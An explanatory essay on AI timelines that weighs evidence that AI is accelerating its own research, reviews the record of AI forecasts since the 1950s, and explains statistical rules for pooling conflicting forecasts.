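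| Estimate of overall speed-up | Source of the estimate | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 5.1 | 26 |

Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up, which Cotra thinks fits her estimate surprisingly well. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised a survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and question framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. The staff reports are consistent with Cotra's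 calculation but add little support to it.

Part of the acceleration has other possible explanations. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, but found no acceleration on a fourth. That earlier acceleration coincided with new training methods and the use of more computation to answer questions, so a faster trend need not come from AI doing research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the recent acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025.

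Outsiders also have to trust METR on the strongest evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could show a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise steady rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations", which left both its researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain.

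According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This helps answer *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), which argued in September that the competitive and anxious culture of AI companies amplifies any concern about AI. Anxiety might explain why employees feel that progress is getting faster, but not why outside evaluators measured an acceleration that surprised them.

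#### Experiments, chips and a loop that feeds itself

Even a real doubling might not lead to an intelligence explosion. In the conversation, Erdil said he mainly disagrees with Kokotajlo about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies have a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data from outside, but better AIs use them so much more efficiently that they build still better AIs. This repeats until software has improved by many orders of magnitude. Erdil thinks the evidence is not good enough to consider this likely.

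An example shows why experiments matter so much here. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Each doubling lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

- If research speed doubles with the number of AI researchers, the second doubling takes 6 × 1.5 / 2 = 4.5 months. Each one after that takes three-quarters as long as the last, so the process would race towards infinity within 24 months unless it hit some physical limit.
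- If research speed grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, as Cotra assumes, the second doubling takes 6 × 1.5 / 1.41 = 6.4 months. Progress gradually slows, and the tenth doubling takes about ten months.

The two cases assume the same AI and the same supply of ideas, and differ only in how far extra researchers can make up for scarce experiments. The second case may be too pessimistic, because better software could also make each AI researcher smarter and better at choosing experiments. If the research needed rose by only 1.3 times with each doubling, progress would speed up even under the square-root rule. Mowshowitz similarly warns in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when something happens.

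Experiments could also set a hard limit on how much AI speeds up software progress. If half the time behind each advance goes into experiments that AI can't shorten, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. METR's main estimate implies that the pace has nearly tripled, which would rule out a limit that low. The 1.4 estimate, which includes all developers, implies a speed-up of 1.9 times, which is still within that limit. METR reported that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

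Patel gives a reason to expect many easy discoveries. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because they already had important parts of the idea. Persistent AIs that can connect results from neighbouring fields are well suited to finding combinations like this. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, but an AI company can use any training recipe that works, even if nobody understands why. This is a good argument that AI will find many improvements quickly, but it doesn't show that there are enough easy ones to keep a loop going for many orders of magnitude.

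Data might also hold AI back, since experts in law or surgery may have to supply examples that AI researchers can't. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict text. This gives the sceptics little support, because the improvements came mainly from better filtering and from synthetic data (text made by AI), which machine-learning researchers can work on without being experts in other fields. The study is less informative about jobs that nobody has documented in detail.

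Anthropic's rate of progress in 2027 should help settle this dispute. As easy ideas run out, its AIs would have to keep getting better at research just to keep progress at twice the old rate. A steady rate would mean that AI's growing help was only making up for harder problems, as Erdil would expect. If progress rose to three or four times the old rate without a matching increase in computing power, and other companies' models showed the same pattern, his doubts about the loop would be hard to maintain.

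### What modest productivity growth shows

National productivity figures have changed much less than AI has. Sceptics argue that if AI could do as much as people claim, companies would be producing far more per hour of work by now. Whether this is a good argument depends on what AI is supposed to be able to do already.

Patel puts IT at about 1% of the economy and says well-defined coding tasks make up a small part of that. If AI doubled what everyone in IT produced, total output would rise by about 1%. Spread over two years, that is half a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations in growth. Research at AI companies is a much smaller share of the economy, so AI could automate all of it without a visible effect on national productivity. Modest growth is therefore almost no evidence against Kokotajlo's argument.

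It is better evidence against the claim that AI is already replacing office workers in general. If companies had given a tenth of all paid work to AI at negligible cost, with total output unchanged, output per hour worked would have risen by 11%. Spread over three years, that would add more than three and a half percentage points a year to productivity growth, which economists would notice. So either AI can't yet do that much ordinary work, or employers haven't given it the work.

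Evidence from AI companies helps separate these explanations, because they have strong reasons to adopt their own products and can do so before anyone else. At Anthropic, Claude led about a quarter of research and development work in August, and people led the rest. Reorganising a company takes time even there, and managers may want people in charge for safety reasons. But people probably led much of that work because Claude couldn't do it well enough, which supports Patel's view that missing abilities hold AI back.

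Those abilities can also change faster than the statistics. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described data suggesting that newer models speed programmers up, unlike the models in its 2025 trial. The data probably understate the effect, because some programmers no longer want to do certain tasks without AI, and it likely helps most with those tasks. Even if a company was right to find AI useless in early 2025, it might have found it useful a year later.

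Sales show that customers are finding more uses for AI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year. He argues that revenue, if anything, understates AI's value, because competition from free models keeps prices low.

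How soon AI becomes a large part of the economy depends heavily on how fast its revenue grows. Starting from $50 billion a year, revenue that grew eightfold annually would reach $3 trillion, about a tenth of American output, in two years. With 3.2-fold growth, it would take three and a half. However, a few months of unusually fast sales can produce an annual rate that doesn't last, and some of the revenue comes from AI companies' own investors and suppliers, or from businesses that are still experimenting.

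Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Amodei that adoption can lag far behind what AI can do, but they disagree with him about how long the lag will last.

New companies offer the clearest way to tell whether AI is held back by a lack of ability or by slow adoption. An accounting firm founded in 2026 has no old software to replace and no staff to retrain. If firms like this produce the same work with a tenth of the people but take years to win customers, AI can do the work and adoption is slow. If they use AI wherever they can and still hire nearly as many accountants as their older rivals, AI can't yet do the job.

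### Whether the history of technology applies

Electric motors are the standard example of slow adoption. American factories began installing them in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains didn't come until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the same belts and shafts. The gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, each driving its own machine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, because companies will have to reorganize their work around it and learn where it can be trusted.

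A software feedback loop needs only a few companies to adopt AI, and those companies have done so quickly. The share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from under 1% to over 26% in six months. The history of electric motors is therefore a poor guide to when somebody will build human-level AI, but a much better one to when that AI will change hospitals, courts and building sites. This makes it more relevant to forecasts of transformative AI that are defined by economic effects.

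Kokotajlo's side can argue that human-level AI would speed up its own adoption. Unlike a motor, which couldn't redesign the factory, an AI as good as top experts could study a company's procedures, rewrite its software and train its staff, or run a competing company. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that intelligence can't easily shorten some steps. An AI might design a medicine in an afternoon, but finding out whether it causes harm after two years takes two years, and a regulator may refuse to approve it sooner, however confident the AI's prediction is.

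Amodei also thinks institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. Narayanan and Kapoor see slow institutions as a reason to expect gradual change, while Amodei fears AI will arrive before institutions are ready. They can both be right if AI companies build very capable systems several years before most of the economy uses them.

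The history of economic growth supports different expectations about AI depending on how far back one looks. Rich countries' income per person has grown by around 2% a year for about 150 years, even as electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers arrived. Someone who extends that trend has no reason to expect AI to break it. But before the Industrial Revolution the world economy took many centuries to double, and in the twentieth century it took a few decades or less. Someone in 1700 who relied on the previous thousand years would have failed to predict that acceleration.

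Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive growth because AI could remove the limit set by the number of workers. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people to do the rest, so output still depended on how many people there were. If AI can do every task, a company can build more workers just as it builds machines, and those workers can produce still more. This seems a good reason not to extend the 2% trend past full automation. Until then, people still have to do part of the work, which can limit the whole process, so the trend remains a reasonable guide.

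The most useful observation would be how long AI takes to go from a successful trial to routine use in a heavily regulated field. Suppose a system matches doctors at diagnosing a group of diseases in careful trials. If most hospitals let it work without a doctor's approval within three years, the electric motor is a bad comparison. If they still require a doctor to approve every case fifteen years later, even though the AI makes fewer mistakes, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about AI's effects, whatever happened inside AI companies.

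### How far apart Kokotajlo and Erdil are

Patel had expected the November conversation to be a debate, but Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on much more than he anticipated. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Their views are closer than those dates suggest. Kokotajlo thinks the probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 is more than 50%, and Erdil thinks it is around 20%.

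If Kokotajlo's figure is exactly 50%, he and Erdil both give at least a 20% chance that such AI arrives before 2029 and at least a 50% chance that it arrives later or never, so their forecasts on this question overlap by 70%. Evidence that is four times as likely if such AI arrives before 2029 as if it doesn't would raise Erdil's 20% to Kokotajlo's 50%. When discussing the software-only singularity itself, Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Raising 10% to 50% would take evidence that is nine times as likely.

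Erdil and Kokotajlo are still far apart when their expected waits are compared as a ratio. In a conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett, which Epoch AI published before Erdil moved his date, Erdil said that his expected wait was about three times Barnett's, and that Barnett's was about three times Amodei's. He recalled the same spacing in his 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, with Cotra in the middle, so his wait was then about nine times Kokotajlo's. Erdil's wait is now about fourteen years and Kokotajlo's is at most two, a ratio of seven or more. The gap in years has narrowed mostly because both waits are shorter. The comparison is rough because Erdil's milestone, full automation, includes physical work and Kokotajlo's does not.

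Kokotajlo and Erdil's points of agreement matter more for decisions than the sevenfold difference between their probabilities. They agreed that either probability is high enough for society to need a realistic plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if that plan requires a global treaty. A precaution worth taking at a 10% chance of superintelligence before 2029 makes sense on either forecast. They disagreed about pausing AI development, which Erdil thinks is premature. If a pause were justified only above a 30% chance, their forecasts alone would lead them to disagree about it.

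Superintelligence arriving in the coming year would be stronger evidence for Kokotajlo's forecast than its absence would be for Erdil's. Suppose Kokotajlo gives it a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and Erdil, spreading his 20% evenly over two years, gives it 10%. If it arrives, the evidence will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by 5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence will favour Erdil's by 90 to 50, or less than 2 to 1, so someone who began the year undecided between them would end it about 64% confident in Erdil's.

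## How earlier forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. But people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. The best-known early predictions gave dates that were far too early. Most forecasts of the past few years have predicted slower progress than occurred, although they mainly concern test scores and revenue, not human-level AI.

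### The founders' predictions

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traced many of the early ones to their original sources and read them in context. The most quoted comes from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. The forecast failed on either date, but in context it was weaker than a forecast of HLMI, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in work that requires flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in some face-to-face services. His 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years is easier to check, and it was also wrong, since that took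 forty years.

The mathematician I. J. Good revised his dates several times. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion of machine-driven science would come in 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century, meaning one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. The 1965 statement is the easiest to defend, because someone who calls events 60% likely, for example, should be wrong four times in ten.

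Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm." In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but the quotation may not be genuine. Minsky denied saying it, and the article had errors elsewhere, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, still lists the quotation among his failed predictions.

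Even then, many researchers expected a much longer wait. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 63 computer scientists who worked in or near AI. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, one expected adult human-level AI in 10 years, 16 in 20 years, 20 in 50 years and 26 in more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the 37 who answered 50 years or less were too early, while the other 26 may still be right. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost all later surveys, although people who would have said 35 may have rounded up because the poll offered few options.

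Muehlhauser also found that the AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. He knew of only three published predictions of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. A small group made bold predictions in the first fifteen years, and most of the field then became more careful, so researchers did not keep promising human-level AI every year and failing.

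A 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave good reasons for doubt by criticising the methods AI researchers were using. AI researchers hardly responded to him at the time. Muehlhauser later expected to find the report weak, but concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of past predictions. It used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

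The most common prediction was that AI was roughly 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones. They also found that, contrary to a popular joke, people did not tend to predict that AI would arrive just before they died. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

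Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they took to show whether a person was an expert actually showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority. An expert who used a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert, and some people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

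Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts clearly differ, although the data are sparse. This removes the evidence that experts forecast like everybody else, but it doesn't show that any group forecasts well. AGI researchers may know more than other people, or they may have chosen their field because they were already optimistic.

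The sample has problems too. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains 65 predictions, after researchers removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries and added some missing ones. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of these came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer predictions publicly also differ from survey respondents. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements from similar people.

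Always forecasting that AI is "twenty years" away is not necessarily a mistake, because if a technology has the same chance of arriving every year, the expected wait never gets shorter. But if AI had had a 50% chance of arriving in any 20-year period, the chance of 70 years without it would have been 0.5^3.5, or about 9%. Someone who said "twenty years" throughout was therefore probably too optimistic, though if the yearly chance is constant, it would not be surprising for AI to arrive soon.

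### The recent record

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks researchers' forecasts for 32 milestones from AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, and judges them "just right" overall. Language models then improved faster than expected. Kelsey Piper and a co-author concluded that the progress of 2022 and 2023 surprised both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that participants in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus had also underestimated progress on benchmarks, even though money was at stake.

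#### The AI Digest survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI published the results. The starting scores below include o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
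| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for mathematics and machine-learning research were almost exactly right. Forecasters were 20 points too low on cybersecurity, partly because many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

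The revenue forecast was the furthest off. The AI Digest had given respondents an outdated starting figure, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so the forecast would have been too low even with the correct starting figure.

These forecasters were atypical. The AI Digest recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, which makes their underestimate of revenue more striking. Their success on benchmarks is weak evidence of how well AI researchers in general would have done.

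#### Todd's scorecard

In October, Benjamin Todd scored several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

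Todd's own forecasts were mostly faster than average, and some were still much too slow:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
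| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time-horizon result may make forecasters look slightly less accurate than they were, because some of the apparent progress since 2025 may come from METR changing its tasks in January 2026.

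Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as the natural continuation of a rise from 2% to 4%, when another doubling would have taken the score from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and the median answer was about 2054. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and two months later, as Mowshowitz reported, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such a result in July 2025,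 and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because it needed a new insight rather than just more work. They were right that it was hard to date, and nobody could tell from the problem itself that AI would soon be producing the insights. Missing one event by 28 years is still only one miss, and a forecaster with a late median can also give a reasonable chance to an early date. Todd gave the result a 7% chance, so the size of his error can be measured. Someone who gave it 50% had rated it about seven times as likely.

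Some forecasts of fast progress have not held up. Todd's median forecast for the revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

#### How the scorers choose

The AI Futures Project compared events with its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that they were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. That is a good result for a detailed story about the near future, especially one that many readers thought absurd. But the estimate combines measures that differed widely. The scenario had the biggest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. AI sped up research less, and worried the public less, than the scenario's early chapters described. The group itself chose the measures,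 decided how to combine them and dropped some older predictions from the comparison.

People with a stake in the results also did most of the other scoring. Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, scored his own forecasts. Epoch AI wrote up the AI Digest survey with help from the AI Futures Project, and the survey's questions were designed around the outlook of *AI 2027*. These interests don't make the figures wrong, since anyone can check a benchmark score. They are more likely to have affected which questions people asked.

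AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks the "loudest" public predictions. By August it had settled five and counted one as a success, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The failures included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

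Todd's scorecard and the Ledger can both be accurate. If company leaders' predictions come true up to a year late, most of them fail when scored only on whether the event happened by the deadline. That scoring treats a prediction that was six months too early the same as one that was decades too early. High-profile predictions also usually forecast fast progress, so a list of them will contain few that underestimated its pace. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions doesn't even have a category for predictions that came true, only "falsified" and "open".

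### Forecasters who changed their dates

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, charts the forecasts of 13 people who have published at least two, along with those of Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Metaculus all moved later, and only Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier. The chart is approximate, because the forecasters used somewhat different definitions and FutureSearch rounded their forecasts to four points in time.

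FutureSearch adds that good Bayesians should not be able to predict which way they will update. If you know that next month you will expect AI to arrive sooner than you do now, you already have a reason to expect it sooner today. This is nearly right, but the rule requires only that the revisions you expect average out to zero, so one direction can still be more likely than the other.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2032. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the next year will be uneventful, which would lower her forecast to 35%, and a 20% chance of a breakthrough, which would raise it to 60%. The average is 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 60%, or 40%. She will probably revise downwards, but this is consistent with her current forecast because the less likely upward revision would be larger. If a breakthrough would raise her forecast only to 45%, the average would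 be 37%, and she should forecast 37% now.

Median dates are even easier to misread, because they tend to move later as time passes. If human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year and the median wait is ten years, the median date moves one year later with every year that AI doesn't arrive. AI has a 7% chance of arriving in the first year, so the forecaster can be 93% sure in advance of having to make that revision.

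The larger changes need a reason beyond the passage of time, such as disappointing models or a flaw in an earlier calculation. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years in the nine months to January 2026. Good's moved from 1978 to about 1994 in eight years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers who had answered the 2016 survey moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076 when asked again in 2019, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

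In 2025 Kokotajlo and the others moved their forecasts later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. This is not a predictable pattern, so it doesn't show that they made an error. Someone whose probability keeps falling and returning to where it started, without getting closer to 0% or 100%, is probably overreacting to news. But one swing is not enough to tell, and thirteen people swinging together is much weaker evidence than thirteen separate cases, because they were all responding to the same models.

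The repeated underestimates of benchmark scores look more like a real error, since forecasters could have learned from each one. But Todd says he had corrected his two mistakes by the end of 2025, and the other forecasters have seen the same results. So moving a current forecast earlier because 2024 forecasts predicted progress that was too slow may count the same evidence twice.

### From next year's scores to a single date

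In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later had a small advantage, but it could easily be chance. On this evidence, accuracy on benchmarks gives almost no reason to prefer either group's date.

Lifland and Erdil have disagreed by decades about when AGI will arrive, mainly because they disagree about what a high benchmark score means for real work. Correctly predicting scores can't settle that. Scores on the five benchmarks also tend to rise together, so a forecaster who guesses the general pace of progress will do well on all of them, which makes getting five right much less impressive than it would be for five unrelated questions.

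Small errors also compound, so a forecaster who looks skilful after one year can still be far off after ten. The median revenue forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the starting figure respondents saw, but revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. A forecaster who repeated that error for five years would end up with a figure about five times too low.

Armstrong and Sotala gave a more general reason to expect poor judgement about the date of human-level AI. Experts do best at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. Somebody who predicts benchmark scores every year can improve, as Todd did, but human-level AI can arrive only once, so nobody can practise predicting it.

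Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found little of value in past forecasts of ten years or more, partly because many were too vague to score. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast existential and catastrophic risks. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, the tournament rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy. Rewarding persuasiveness gives forecasters an incentive before the answers are known, but persuasive reasons can still be wrong.

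Overconfidence can show up before anyone knows the answers. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the result. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could contain the result. He found the same overconfidence on every question. If people are this overconfident about programming contests two years away, their 80% intervals for human-level AI are probably also too narrow.

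AI systems may soon produce many of these forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on other kinds. Human track records also don't show how skill on traditional questions carries over to other kinds.

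## Ways to combine conflicting forecasts

No forecaster's record is good enough to settle when human-level AI will arrive, so a reader of conflicting forecasts may want to combine them, which statisticians call pooling. The standard pooling rules can give quite different answers, mainly because they treat extreme forecasts differently.

Suppose three forecasters, Ana, Ben and Carl, give the following probabilities that human-level AI arrives by the end of each year. The last three rows show the pooled probabilities.

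| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Ben | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| Carl | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Average of probabilities | 28% | 52% | 73% |
| Median | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 21% | 52% | 77% |

### The main rules

The simplest rule averages the probabilities. With n forecasters,

P = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

The simple average for 2030 is (60% + 20% + 5%) / 3, or about 28%. A reader who trusts some forecasters more can give them larger weights, as long as the weights add up to 1.

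The median is the middle probability, or the average of the middle two if n is even. Here the middle one is always Ben's.

The geometric mean of odds takes three steps:

1. Convert each probability to odds, o = p / (1 − p). For 2030, Ana's odds are 1.5, Ben's are 0.25 and Carl's are about 0.053.
2. Multiply the odds and take the nth root: O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n). The cube root of 0.0197 is 0.27.
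3. Convert back to a probability: P = O / (1 + O), or 21%.

A fourth rule averages dates. For any probability q, let tᵢ(q) be the date when forecaster i's probability reaches q. The pooled date is

T(q) = (t₁(q) + t₂(q) + … + tₙ(q)) / n

If each forecaster's probability rises linearly between the points in the table, starting from zero at the end of 2026, Ana reaches 50% in early 2030, Ben in mid-2039 and Carl at the end of 2060. The average of these dates is in 2043, about three years after their average probability reaches 50%. Averaging dates may be impossible at 80%, because Carl has not reached 80% by 2060 and never will if he gives "never" more than a 20% chance.

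The other rules differ most when someone gives a probability close to 0% or 100%. If Carl lowered his 2030 forecast from 5% to 0.1%, the average would fall only from 28% to 27% and the median would stay at 20%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 21% to 7%. If he said 0%, the geometric mean would also give 0%, whatever Ana and Ben forecast.

Whether a pooled forecast should respond so strongly depends on why Carl is so sure. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example where it should. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees it. Each gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and 49.98% to each of the others. Averaging leaves the third bed at 49.98%, even though the two searches together have almost ruled out the other beds. The geometric rule for several outcomes gives the third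 bed about 95%. It multiplies the two people's probabilities for each bed, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging the probabilities directly instead. Suppose a person hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If one of the experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, the correct probability is 5.5%.

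Disagreements about human-level AI are usually more like this second case. People such as Ana and Carl often have much the same evidence but disagree about whether automated research will keep speeding itself up. If one of those views is roughly right, averaging the forecasters' probabilities is the better default. Averaging also gives the same answer however we divide up the future. But if we apply the geometric rule to four periods (up to 2030, 2031–2040, 2041–2060, and later or never) instead of to each deadline separately, the pooled probability of human-level AI by 2060 drops from 77% to 73%.

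### Disagreement and the width of the result

Averaging probabilities tends to spread the result out when forecasters disagree. In the example, the average puts 45% of the probability between 2030 and 2060, compared with about 55% for the geometric mean of odds and 60% for the median.

The effect is easier to see with the formula that Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give in their review of fifty years of research. If forecaster i has weight wᵢ, a mean date of μᵢ and a variance of σᵢ², the averaged distribution has a mean date μ and a variance of

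σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum measures the forecasters' own uncertainty and the second measures their disagreement. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl were much surer, with bell curves centred on 2030, 2039 and 2060, each with a standard deviation of only two years. Their mean dates average 2043. The first sum is 4 and the second is 158, so the pooled standard deviation is the square root of 162, or nearly 13 years.

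Averaging their dates instead gives a bell curve centred on 2043 with a standard deviation of two years. This curve puts 95% probability on arrival between 2039 and 2047, a period in which both Ana and Carl consider arrival almost impossible. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the same contrast with two bell curves. Averaging the probabilities leaves two humps, while averaging the values at each probability level, as the date rule does, produces one hump between the original two.

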